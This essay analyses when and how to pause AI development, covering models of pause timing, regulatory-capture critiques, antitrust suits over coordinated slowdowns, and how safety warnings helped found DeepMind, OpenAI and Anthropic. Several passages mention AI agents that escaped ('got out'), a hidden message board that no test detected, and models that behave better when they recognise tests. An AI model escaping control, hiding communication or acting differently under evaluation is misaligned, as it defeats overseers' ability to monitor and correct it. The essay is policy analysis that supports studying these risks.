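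If developers could also shorten Phase 1, Bostrom's model often favours doing so. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the five years entirely and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. By his formulas, the risk at launch would be about 26 percent, compared with 20 percent if Phase 1 ran its normal course. People alive today would accept the extra 6 points to get the benefits five years sooner. At an initial risk of 80 percent, shortening Phase 1 gains them nothing.

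He also tries a version in which developers don't know the risk but can run imperfect safety tests and use the results to decide when to deploy. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause, because good results let developers stop waiting.

### Whose lives the model counts

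Bostrom counts only people now alive, which is why his best plan ends with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a plan that looks reckless to most people. He notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of one person in five, although humanity would be sure to survive only in the second case.

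In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges the people he does count, because most of them would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He further objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

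A reader of the online version of Bostrom's paper added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this moral view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately.

The objections weaken Bostrom's advice to hurry through Phase 1 more than his advice to pause later. Developers should hurry through Phase 1, and keep the later pause short, only if delay does great harm. Someone who cares about future generations might want a long pause in both phases, but can still agree that researchers learn more from a month with the real system than from a month without it. If patience for a pause and developers' lead over their rivals are limited, there is a reason to save both for later, even for someone with Haggstrom's values.

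### Two limits on a pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a government could promise about a takeoff without knowing how productive safety research will be. It wants to keep two limits:

- A limit on danger. In no month may the chance of catastrophe go above about 4.8 percent.
- A limit on delay. AI may not reach any level of capability more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might need only about a year to catch up.

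Neither the monthly ceiling on danger nor the 12-month limit on delay is strict. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for the whole takeoff, the total chance of catastrophe could reach 77 percent. But meeting both limits is hard. Without safety research, the last and strongest model in the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. They have at most 30 months, made up of 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 of permitted delay.

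If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, which is too long. The break-even point is 0.57 times the assumed productivity, below which no combination of pauses and slowdowns can stay within both limits.

Gan then describes a policy that does keep them. The company first spends a year putting all its compute into safety research. It then follows the same full-speed path a year late. Because its compute has grown, this takes only an eighth of the total, and the rest goes to safety research. The policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

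Gan assumes that a month of safety research, with the 5 percent of compute that companies normally give it, removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The two thresholds correspond to about 4.8 and 5.8 percent a month. Nobody has measured the true figure. Gan chose his figure so that the model would match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

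Under the policy, customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need only 7.5 months of learning and could serve some customers afterwards. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

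All of this assumes that what researchers learn from the first model in the takeoff still protects people from the last. Belrose's argument gives reason to doubt this. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless as models grow stronger, the year of learning followed by a replay no longer stays within both limits, even at the productivity Gan assumes.

### Early or late in the takeoff

An early pause can still reduce risk even if half the knowledge gained from it fades. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which a company moves its capability research compute to safety, then follows its original path a year late. In this comparison, pausing at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the knowledge lasts, and to about 31 percent if half of it fades.

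Starting later gives worse results in most versions. The first figure in the table is Gan's, and the others come from putting later dates into his formulas.

| Start of a 12-month safety pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% |

A late pause does worse because the company has already gone through much of the danger without protection, and because it spends the year using a more dangerous model. If the company waits until late in the takeoff, the danger can also exceed the monthly limit before the pause begins. At full speed, this happens after about 13 months.

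Gan finds one case in which waiting clearly helps, when both safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge fades. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, which gives a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Either change alone makes almost no difference. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause at the start already removes 89 percent of the danger in every later month, so better timing can reduce the risk only a little further. If safety research were much less effective than he assumes, waiting could help more.

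Bostrom and Gan reach different advice mainly because two of their assumptions differ. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, safety research goes about 23 times as fast when the real system arrives, and almost 10 times as fast on average over the first 1.3 years. Gan tests only a threefold increase. Bostrom also assumes that AI can't cause the catastrophe until developers deploy it, whereas in Gan's model the company's strongest system stays dangerous throughout the pause. The breakouts of 2026 make Bostrom's assumption about deployment doubtful.

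They also mean different things by an early pause. Gan's takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering, far beyond what GPT-4 could do. His results favour stopping at that point over stopping a year later, but they don't show that a pause in 2023 would have helped. Amodei's opinion that the models were too weak to teach researchers much is harder to answer for 2023. Some advocates accept that 2023 may have been too soon but deny that 2026 is.

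Whether an early pause makes a later one harder depends on who pauses. A company or country that stops alone for a year may lose the lead it would need to stop again. If all the leading developers stop together, they keep their relative positions, but the pause still tests the patience of voters and governments. Nobody knows how much patience they have, or whether a first pause would exhaust it or make a second one seem more normal.

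### Finding the right moment

Advocates object that "pause later" assumes somebody will recognise the right moment. Because half of the progress in Gan's takeoff comes in the last three months, pausing a few months too late adds much more risk than pausing a few months too early. Even in the case that most favours waiting, starting a pause nine months too early adds only 3 points of risk. In the main scenario, pausing at month 15 instead of month 0 adds 35 points.

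A shock can make a company pause. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He later said developers might have to slow down to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities. But OpenAI paused after its agents had got out, and if a more capable system got out, there might not be time to pause.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Help from AI with alignment research shortens the time they need. On this view, developers would pause whenever their safety work fell behind, possibly several times, rather than at one chosen moment.

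Someone still has to decide when safety research has fallen behind. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed using test results to decide. Developers would regularly test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would analyse the danger, take precautions, and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds. This ties the pause to evidence instead of a date, but it works only if the tests detect the danger. Models that recognise tests can behave better during them, and no test had detected the message board at OpenAI.

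A later pause needs preparation. Companies have to agree on tests and thresholds, governments need the legal power to enforce a stop, and inspectors need a way to confirm that training has ended. If most of the danger comes within three months, it will be too late to start this work once the danger appears. The July 2026 open letter from frontier lab employees asked for these tools without asking for a pause. Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own research on self-improving AI as a reason to build them (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

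Building the tools for a pause doesn't require anyone to stop work, so it uses up little patience and gives up no lead. People who agree with Bostrom that the best pause comes late therefore have good reason to support calls for preparation now, even if they oppose calls for an immediate halt.

### What researchers could measure

Gan concludes that a government most needs to know how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. To choose between an early and a late pause, the government would also need to know how much faster researchers learn when they can study a stronger model.

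A company could get rough answers from models it already has. It could give one team an older model and another team a newer one, with equal time and compute, and ask both to develop methods that prevent sabotage or deception. It could then test both sets of methods on a stronger model that neither team had seen. If the first team's methods worked nearly as well as the second's, an early pause would lose little. If only the second team's methods worked, Belrose and Bostrom would have a much stronger case.

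The experiment would measure failures that researchers can provoke in a test, such as hiding an unauthorised change, but a catastrophic loss of control may come from failures that none of the three models can show. A method that halves the rate of small deceptions might lower that risk by more than half, or not at all, so the results couldn't simply replace Gan's 8.3 percent. They could still show whether knowledge gained from one generation of models quickly becomes less useful for the next. A company could run the comparison during a pause, since it requires no new frontier model.

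## Do slowdown proposals strengthen the largest AI companies?

A pause that binds every developer would stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, but it might also protect large companies' lead over small ones. Some critics think this is why the heads of the biggest labs now ask for a slowdown. They call it regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies that lawmakers meant to restrain. If the critics are right, campaigners who share Sanders's dislike of "Big Tech oligarchs" are helping to entrench them.

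### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), published when he worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US antitrust and consumer protection agency. He observed that businesses often want the shelter of regulation, as London's weavers did when they won a clause on cloth in Magna Carta. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour want protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses that threaten profits and jobs".

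His title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that bootleggers liked these laws because legal alcohol competed with their moonshine. Legislators might never have passed a ban just to please bootleggers, but Baptists wanted the same ban for moral reasons and made it respectable. The two groups didn't have to cooperate or even like each other.

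Forty years later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *AI Will Save the World* (2023), which has a section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). Altman had recently recommended that the government license AI systems above a certain capability, though he said that he too opposed regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023). A licensing requirement is a clear barrier to entry. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he also had money at stake.

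The model fits the calls for a slowdown only if the rules campaigners ask for would make the leading companies richer and those companies lobby for those rules.

### What a freeze would do to the market

Several competitors of the leading AI companies argued against a slowdown in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, from September 2026. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that in an industry-wide freeze, the company with the strongest model when it began would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Toronto startup Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the few labs that already have the most compute, capital and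 distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, recommended scepticism towards any company that asks for regulation to protect its own position.

Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner under President Biden, said that when rivals can no longer win customers with a better product, they sell themselves to the dominant company or go out of business.

Bellamy's argument works if every company has to stop improving its models. Most pause proposals would instead forbid training models more capable than the best that exist. Under the 2023 open letter, a company with a weaker model could have kept training until it matched GPT-4. Under such a limit, Bellamy's institute could make up its six months while OpenAI and Anthropic could not advance. Several companies would then have equally good models and would have to compete on price, which would hurt the leaders most. The leaders would keep their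 customers and data centres, so Frosst's worry about compute and distribution would still apply, but they would lose their lead in model quality.

Critics of a pause sometimes argue both that it lets rivals catch up and that it prevents them from catching up. Both can happen, but only to different rivals. A Chinese company that the pause doesn't cover gains ground, while an American startup that must follow it can't advance.

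A true freeze could also do harm before it starts. If whoever leads on the last day keeps the lead, each company has a reason to hurry. Serious talk of a freeze could therefore speed up the race for a while, even if no law followed. This is an inference from incentives. A ceiling that let followers catch up would weaken the incentive to hurry.

Regulation short of a freeze can favour large companies because its fixed costs take a smaller share of their revenue. If audits and paperwork cost every developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, 2 percent for one that takes in $500 million, and 20 percent for a startup that takes in $50 million. The startup may give up or fail to find investors.

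The leaders might save money, too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an October 2026 essay, argues that the race forces them to spend enormous sums on training and expansion. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs grew faster and its losses widened. If all the leaders slowed together, those losing money could cut spending without fear that a competitor would pass them. But investors in these companies are paying for future growth, and slower development may reduce a company's market value by more than it saves on chips.

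### Slowing down together

Companies that agree to raise prices or cut production form a cartel, which the law forbids because it harms customers. Labs that agree to improve their products more slowly do something similar.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made that argument in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They say the companies mostly made their deal in public on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that day, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each agreed with it. The plaintiffs say the deal will slow improvements to products that people pay for every month. They trace the coordination to the employees'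 letter of July 2026, whose signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among competitors. They don't mind if a company slows down on its own for safety, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI could "kill us all" if such private agreements control its safety.

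The case is still at an early stage. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and move them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That decision did not address whether the companies broke the law. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may state similar opinions in public on the same day.

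Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in the September essay he asked the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

The American Conservative cites an older parallel, in which American railway companies that wanted to keep prices up lobbied for a rule that every railway publish its rates. Publishing the rates exposed secret discounts, so no member of the cartel could quietly undercut the others. Amodei's embedded evaluators could similarly let each lab see that its rivals are keeping to the agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators for this purpose.

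Safety agreements and cartels work in nearly the same way, and both can use inspectors, but they differ in what the companies restrain. When the railway discounts stopped, customers lost cheap fares and the public gained nothing. If faster AI development endangers people who never bought a subscription, slowing it protects them, and that benefit has to be weighed against subscribers' losses. Congress would weigh both if it regulated AI, as the plaintiffs prefer. But Trump has rejected such regulation, so for now a ruling against private agreements might leave the labs with only unilateral restraint, which they say they can't sustain.

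### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can sustain a slowdown on their own. In a post of 13 September, reprinted by Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet that agrees with him, he wrote that the two companies are the frontier, with a duopoly and, by their own account, a widening lead. He said that if their unreleased models scare them, they should slow down, and he would support it. But he said they should "stop pretending" that they need anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law, or evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier.

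He also gave them selfish reasons to do it. A damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability claims, and after the breach at Hugging Face, customers want reliable models more than powerful ones. He concluded that if the companies hold out for their favourite regulation first, everyone will know the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

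Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model as soon as it can. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the point to a small degree, with pauses and delays of a few weeks. If their lead is as large as he thinks, they could wait longer at little risk.

But his test doesn't distinguish a sincere lab from a cynical one. A lab that wants to exclude competitors would refuse to stop alone, and so would a lab that fears the technology and expects a less careful rival to take its place. If two labs lead, each has this worry about the other. In Gan's model with three equal labs, one lab stopping alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would.

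They could solve that by stopping together, which Sacks also recommends. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build ...". In the same post, he dismissed their request for an antitrust waiver. Five days later, the four subscribers sued them over an alleged agreement to do something much milder.

### Do warnings sell the product?

Another suspicion is that AI companies warn about their products partly to attract investors. A company that says its product might escape human control is also implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

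The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents arguments that slowdown proposals strengthen the largest AI companies. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook, thinks the calls for caution are meant to win over investors before the companies sell shares to the public. If the largest companies look like the safest investment, he argues, they will attract money and chips while smaller competitors struggle, a result he calls "a wall or a moat". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of extinction suits the companies because it draws attention away from subjects they find less comfortable, such as military uses of AI and the environmental cost of data centres.

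Anthropic's share sale on 19 November supports part of this. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so years of warnings had not frightened investors away. The company's filing with the securities regulator described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Amodei warns the public about this cycle. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complained in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company presents it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

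The filing's selling point, though, is the capability. A buyer who had never heard a warning would still learn from it that Claude helps to build Claude. To show that the warnings add anything, someone would have to find that investors pay more, or customers buy more, after a warning than after an equally impressive announcement without one. Rolfes gives an analyst's opinion without making that comparison. Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, so nobody could have checked its share price for a reaction before November.

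The warnings are also an unlikely advertising strategy because they can be used against the companies in court. On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI. Their complaint quotes leading figures at all five companies acknowledging the threat, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The only customers who have gone to court over the slowdown did so because they want their subscriptions to improve faster.

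The theory also doesn't explain people who warn after giving up their stake in the product's success. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears, advised Coxon before the resignation. Kokotajlo is also suspicious of the companies, but unlike Rolfes, he thinks they talk about safety to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. On that view, the companies' calls hinder a real slowdown and don't much resemble a plot to impose one.

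### Who bears each rule

Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends mostly on what it limits and whom it exempts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this threshold when Sacks accused Anthropic of undermining startups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. In the example of the $10 million compliance cost, a threshold like that would exempt the startup.

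| Rule | Who loses most | Can followers still catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Every company stops improving its models | Followers | No |
| Nobody trains a model above the current frontier | Leaders | Yes, up to the frontier |
| Nobody builds new data centres | Companies with few chips of their own | With difficulty |
| Outside audits for every developer | Small developers, relative to revenue | Yes, at a higher cost |
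| Audits only for companies above a size threshold | Leaders | Yes |
| The same cap on research compute for everyone | Leaders, who have the most compute | Yes, more easily than now |
| Strict testing of open-weight models and limits on distillation | Open-source developers, and followers who copy leaders | With difficulty |

Sanders's draft moratorium on data centres falls in the third row, although few politicians are more hostile to the big AI companies. A ban on new sites makes existing ones scarcer and more valuable, and the leaders already own or rent many of them. It would hinder the leaders' plans to expand, but it would hurt a newcomer without a data centre more. The AI Futures Project's cap on research compute would instead reduce the leaders' advantage. If every lab may use the same amount, a lab with ten times as many chips can't use the extra ones to speed up its research.

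Audits can favour the largest companies if those companies influence the auditors, even when the threshold spares small companies. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the labs want to set the terms of the audits and choose particular evaluators, rather than get more oversight from that centre. Sacks claims that METR, the evaluator that Amodei suggested, is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative adds that METR received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

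Those ties are a good reason for the government to choose the auditors. They are weaker evidence that METR has been lenient with Anthropic, because METR has sharply criticised the company's risk reports.

The large companies disagree about the last row of the table, open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed a July 2026 letter in favour of a permissive policy towards these models, and Anthropic refused, according to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban them as a category, but he supports mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Both could burden the cheap competitors that threaten Anthropic's prices. Of the companies' positions, this one fits the bootlegger story best, and it has little to do with a pause. It is also odd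 behaviour for a cartel, since most of the other supposed members took the opposite side. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, told Trump that there has been too much alarm about AI and that companies can pace themselves.

### What the companies lobby for

Lobbyists for the leading labs seem, on the whole, to be asking for weaker rules, which is evidence against the idea that the labs want strict rules to shut out competitors.

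Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits, Axios reports. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, while OpenAI reportedly pressured the law's supporters with legal threats, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, alleges that Anthropic also tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

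The clearest document is a draft federal law that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in the autumn of 2026. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. Anthropic's version would override more state law and require more transparency, but its enforcement was weaker. Charlie Bullock, a policy analyst quoted there, thought its rules on auditors were better in some respects, but that it gave the government almost no power to write new rules and much less power to shut down a model in an emergency.

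thezvi concluded that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Bullock offered a kinder explanation, which is that a hostile president could abuse those powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic has some reason to think so, since it is in court with the Trump administration over limits on military use of its models.

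Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft turned proposals the company had been making for months into legal language and left out newer ideas, including pacing, that Anthropic had not yet drafted. He promised to rewrite the part on state law so that states would keep a larger role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators.

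All of this looks more like an attempt to replace many possible strict laws with one mild law than an attempt to overwhelm startups with regulation. That is also a kind of regulatory capture, and arguably a more likely one. A company that says AI might kill everyone gains a reputation for responsibility, and legislators may then accept its draft as the serious option. For people who want a slowdown, this is a different danger from the one Andreessen described. Their campaign could end in a law that barely restrains the leading companies, hardly affects their competitors, and stops states from doing more.

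Amodei answered the charge of bad faith by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill. Besides the delayed models and strict filters, he named its support for SB 53 and export controls, and a recent gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. According to thezvi, he remarked that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them. That is true, and it is a weakness of the bootlegger theory when people apply it to motives. Export controls do hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Amodei may still sincerely support them. Reed Albergotti, a journalist who has covered the industry for years, considered Sacks's earlier claim that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he judged that the company's leaders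 "aren't faking it".

### Campaigners against Anthropic

Many sincere advocates of slowing AI have turned against the companies said to benefit from their proposals. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

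The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and the head of its American branch both signed. So did Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, and Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban. Other signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. More than 1,000 people had signed within days. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything", said Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, quoted in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

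This makes it hard to believe that the movement for a pause is a front for the companies. It doesn't refute Yandle, because his model concerns the effect of a rule, and Baptists can despise bootleggers and still help them. The November lawsuit by the four nonprofits is better evidence about that effect. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying any new models. Such an order would leave the market to Cohere, Perplexity and Bellamy's institute, which could carry on. That raises the opposite worry from capture, that the work would move to developers whom nobody is watching.

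Money still ties part of the movement to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety says that the company's leaders built most AI safety organisations and are the field's "roughly ... sole funder", and that people in the field hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs. The public offering will increase those grants, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The centre is arguing against Anthropic and gives no figures for its funding claim. But if it is even partly right, the people best able to notice a rule that favours Anthropic have a reason to keep quiet about it.

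### Who profits and who is right

The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drinking on Sundays. Likewise, a limit on AI training that would prevent a catastrophe would still do so if it made Anthropic's shareholders rich. Anthropic's opposition wouldn't make an ineffective limit a good rule.

A company's profit does affect how much weight its claims deserve. Amodei's support for a rule that would help Anthropic is weaker evidence that the rule is necessary than support from someone who gains nothing. The same standard applies to everyone in the dispute. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, Huang sells chips, and Cohere, Perplexity and the Institute of Foundation Models would all like to catch up with the leaders. Scher and colleagues have no product that a treaty would protect, and they argue for stricter limits than any company has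 proposed.

If the leading companies would profit from a rule, that is also a reason to read its details, where any favours to them usually are. Lawmakers who find a favour can remove it and keep the limit. For example, they can exempt small developers from the paperwork, let other developers train models as capable as the leaders', have the government choose the auditors, and leave states free to pass stronger laws. If a necessary rule still enriches the leading companies, lawmakers can tax the gain.

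## Did warnings about AI help create the companies racing to build it?

Several of the companies racing towards superintelligence were founded by people who feared it. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, described this pattern to Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. OpenAI set out to be safer than DeepMind, Anthropic set out to be safer than OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI after warning about AI for more than ten years. Salon (2024) went further, arguing that nobody has done more to speed up the race than the "AI doomers". If so, warnings about AI were backfiring before anyone campaigned for a pause.

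### How a warning recruits a builder

To convince people that superintelligence is dangerous, you have to convince them that it is possible. You also tell them that it could decide everyone's future, so it matters who builds it. Some listeners will conclude that nobody should build it, but others will think that somebody will build it anyway and that it should be someone careful, such as themselves or someone they fund.

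That reasoning can be sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the current leader builds the AI first and 10 percent if a more careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of getting there first, its joining the race lowers the overall chance of catastrophe to 16.7 percent. But another competitor also makes everyone hurry, and if the extra haste raises each lab's risk by more than a fifth, the newcomer has raised the overall chance instead.

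Founders have to estimate these numbers for themselves, and those who overrate their own carefulness are the likeliest to go ahead.

### DeepMind, 2010

DeepMind's two scientific founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a lecture on AI safety, according to Mallaby. Legg co-founded the company in 2010. In an interview the next year, he put a 50 percent chance on human-level AI by 2028, a prediction he had first made years before DeepMind existed, TIME reports. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He thought too few people knew about the danger, but that awareness could also do harm, because an arms race might follow if big companies or governments began to "secretly panic".

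Legg also told TIME that he used to bring up the timing and risks of AGI to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he valued those who could think comfortably about it. For him, at least, talking about the danger was also a way to find people who took the technology seriously.

People worried about superintelligence also helped DeepMind get funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants a global ban, helped introduce its founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. The investor Peter Thiel backed the company in 2010, partly because it was a contrarian bet, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. By late 2012 Thiel considered AI too expensive and too mainstream to invest more, and in 2014 DeepMind, short of funds, sold itself to Google.

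Of the four companies, DeepMind probably had the most trouble finding money elsewhere, so the warnings may have made the most difference there. Without them, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. But if AI was already mainstream by late 2012, other investors would soon have paid for similar work, and Google could have hired many of the same researchers. The warnings may have gained DeepMind a few years. Those years mattered because DeepMind's progress inside Google became the main reason for starting OpenAI.

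### OpenAI, 2015

The best evidence about OpenAI's origin is an email that Sam Altman sent Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

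A month later Altman proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter about regulating AI. Altman suggested holding it until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed.

Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky had been criticising Altman's work in public, so the first claim may be partly a jab. The claim about starting OpenAI is consistent with the emails, although they don't mention Yudkowsky by name.

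Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury didn't settle which account was right, because it rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The emails are better evidence than either side's courtroom account, though the people writing them were recruiting one another to a cause and had reasons to sound noble.

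The emails also show how the new lab added to the race. Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's first employees, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wanted to pay still more, arguing that otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

The field was going to grow quickly even without OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent. Facebook was already offering some researchers around a million dollars a year. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the computation used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year in the mid-2010s.

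But without OpenAI, the other companies might have developed in a different direction. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind's researchers disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force, underestimated how much models would improve with size, and fell behind for a while around 2019. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, so somebody would probably have tried very large language models before long. OpenAI probably made this happen sooner, but nobody can measure how much sooner.

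### Anthropic, 2021

Dario Amodei writes that he joined the AI field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medicine, and only then came to see how serious the risks were. So warnings didn't draw him into AI, but worry about it later affected what he built and where.

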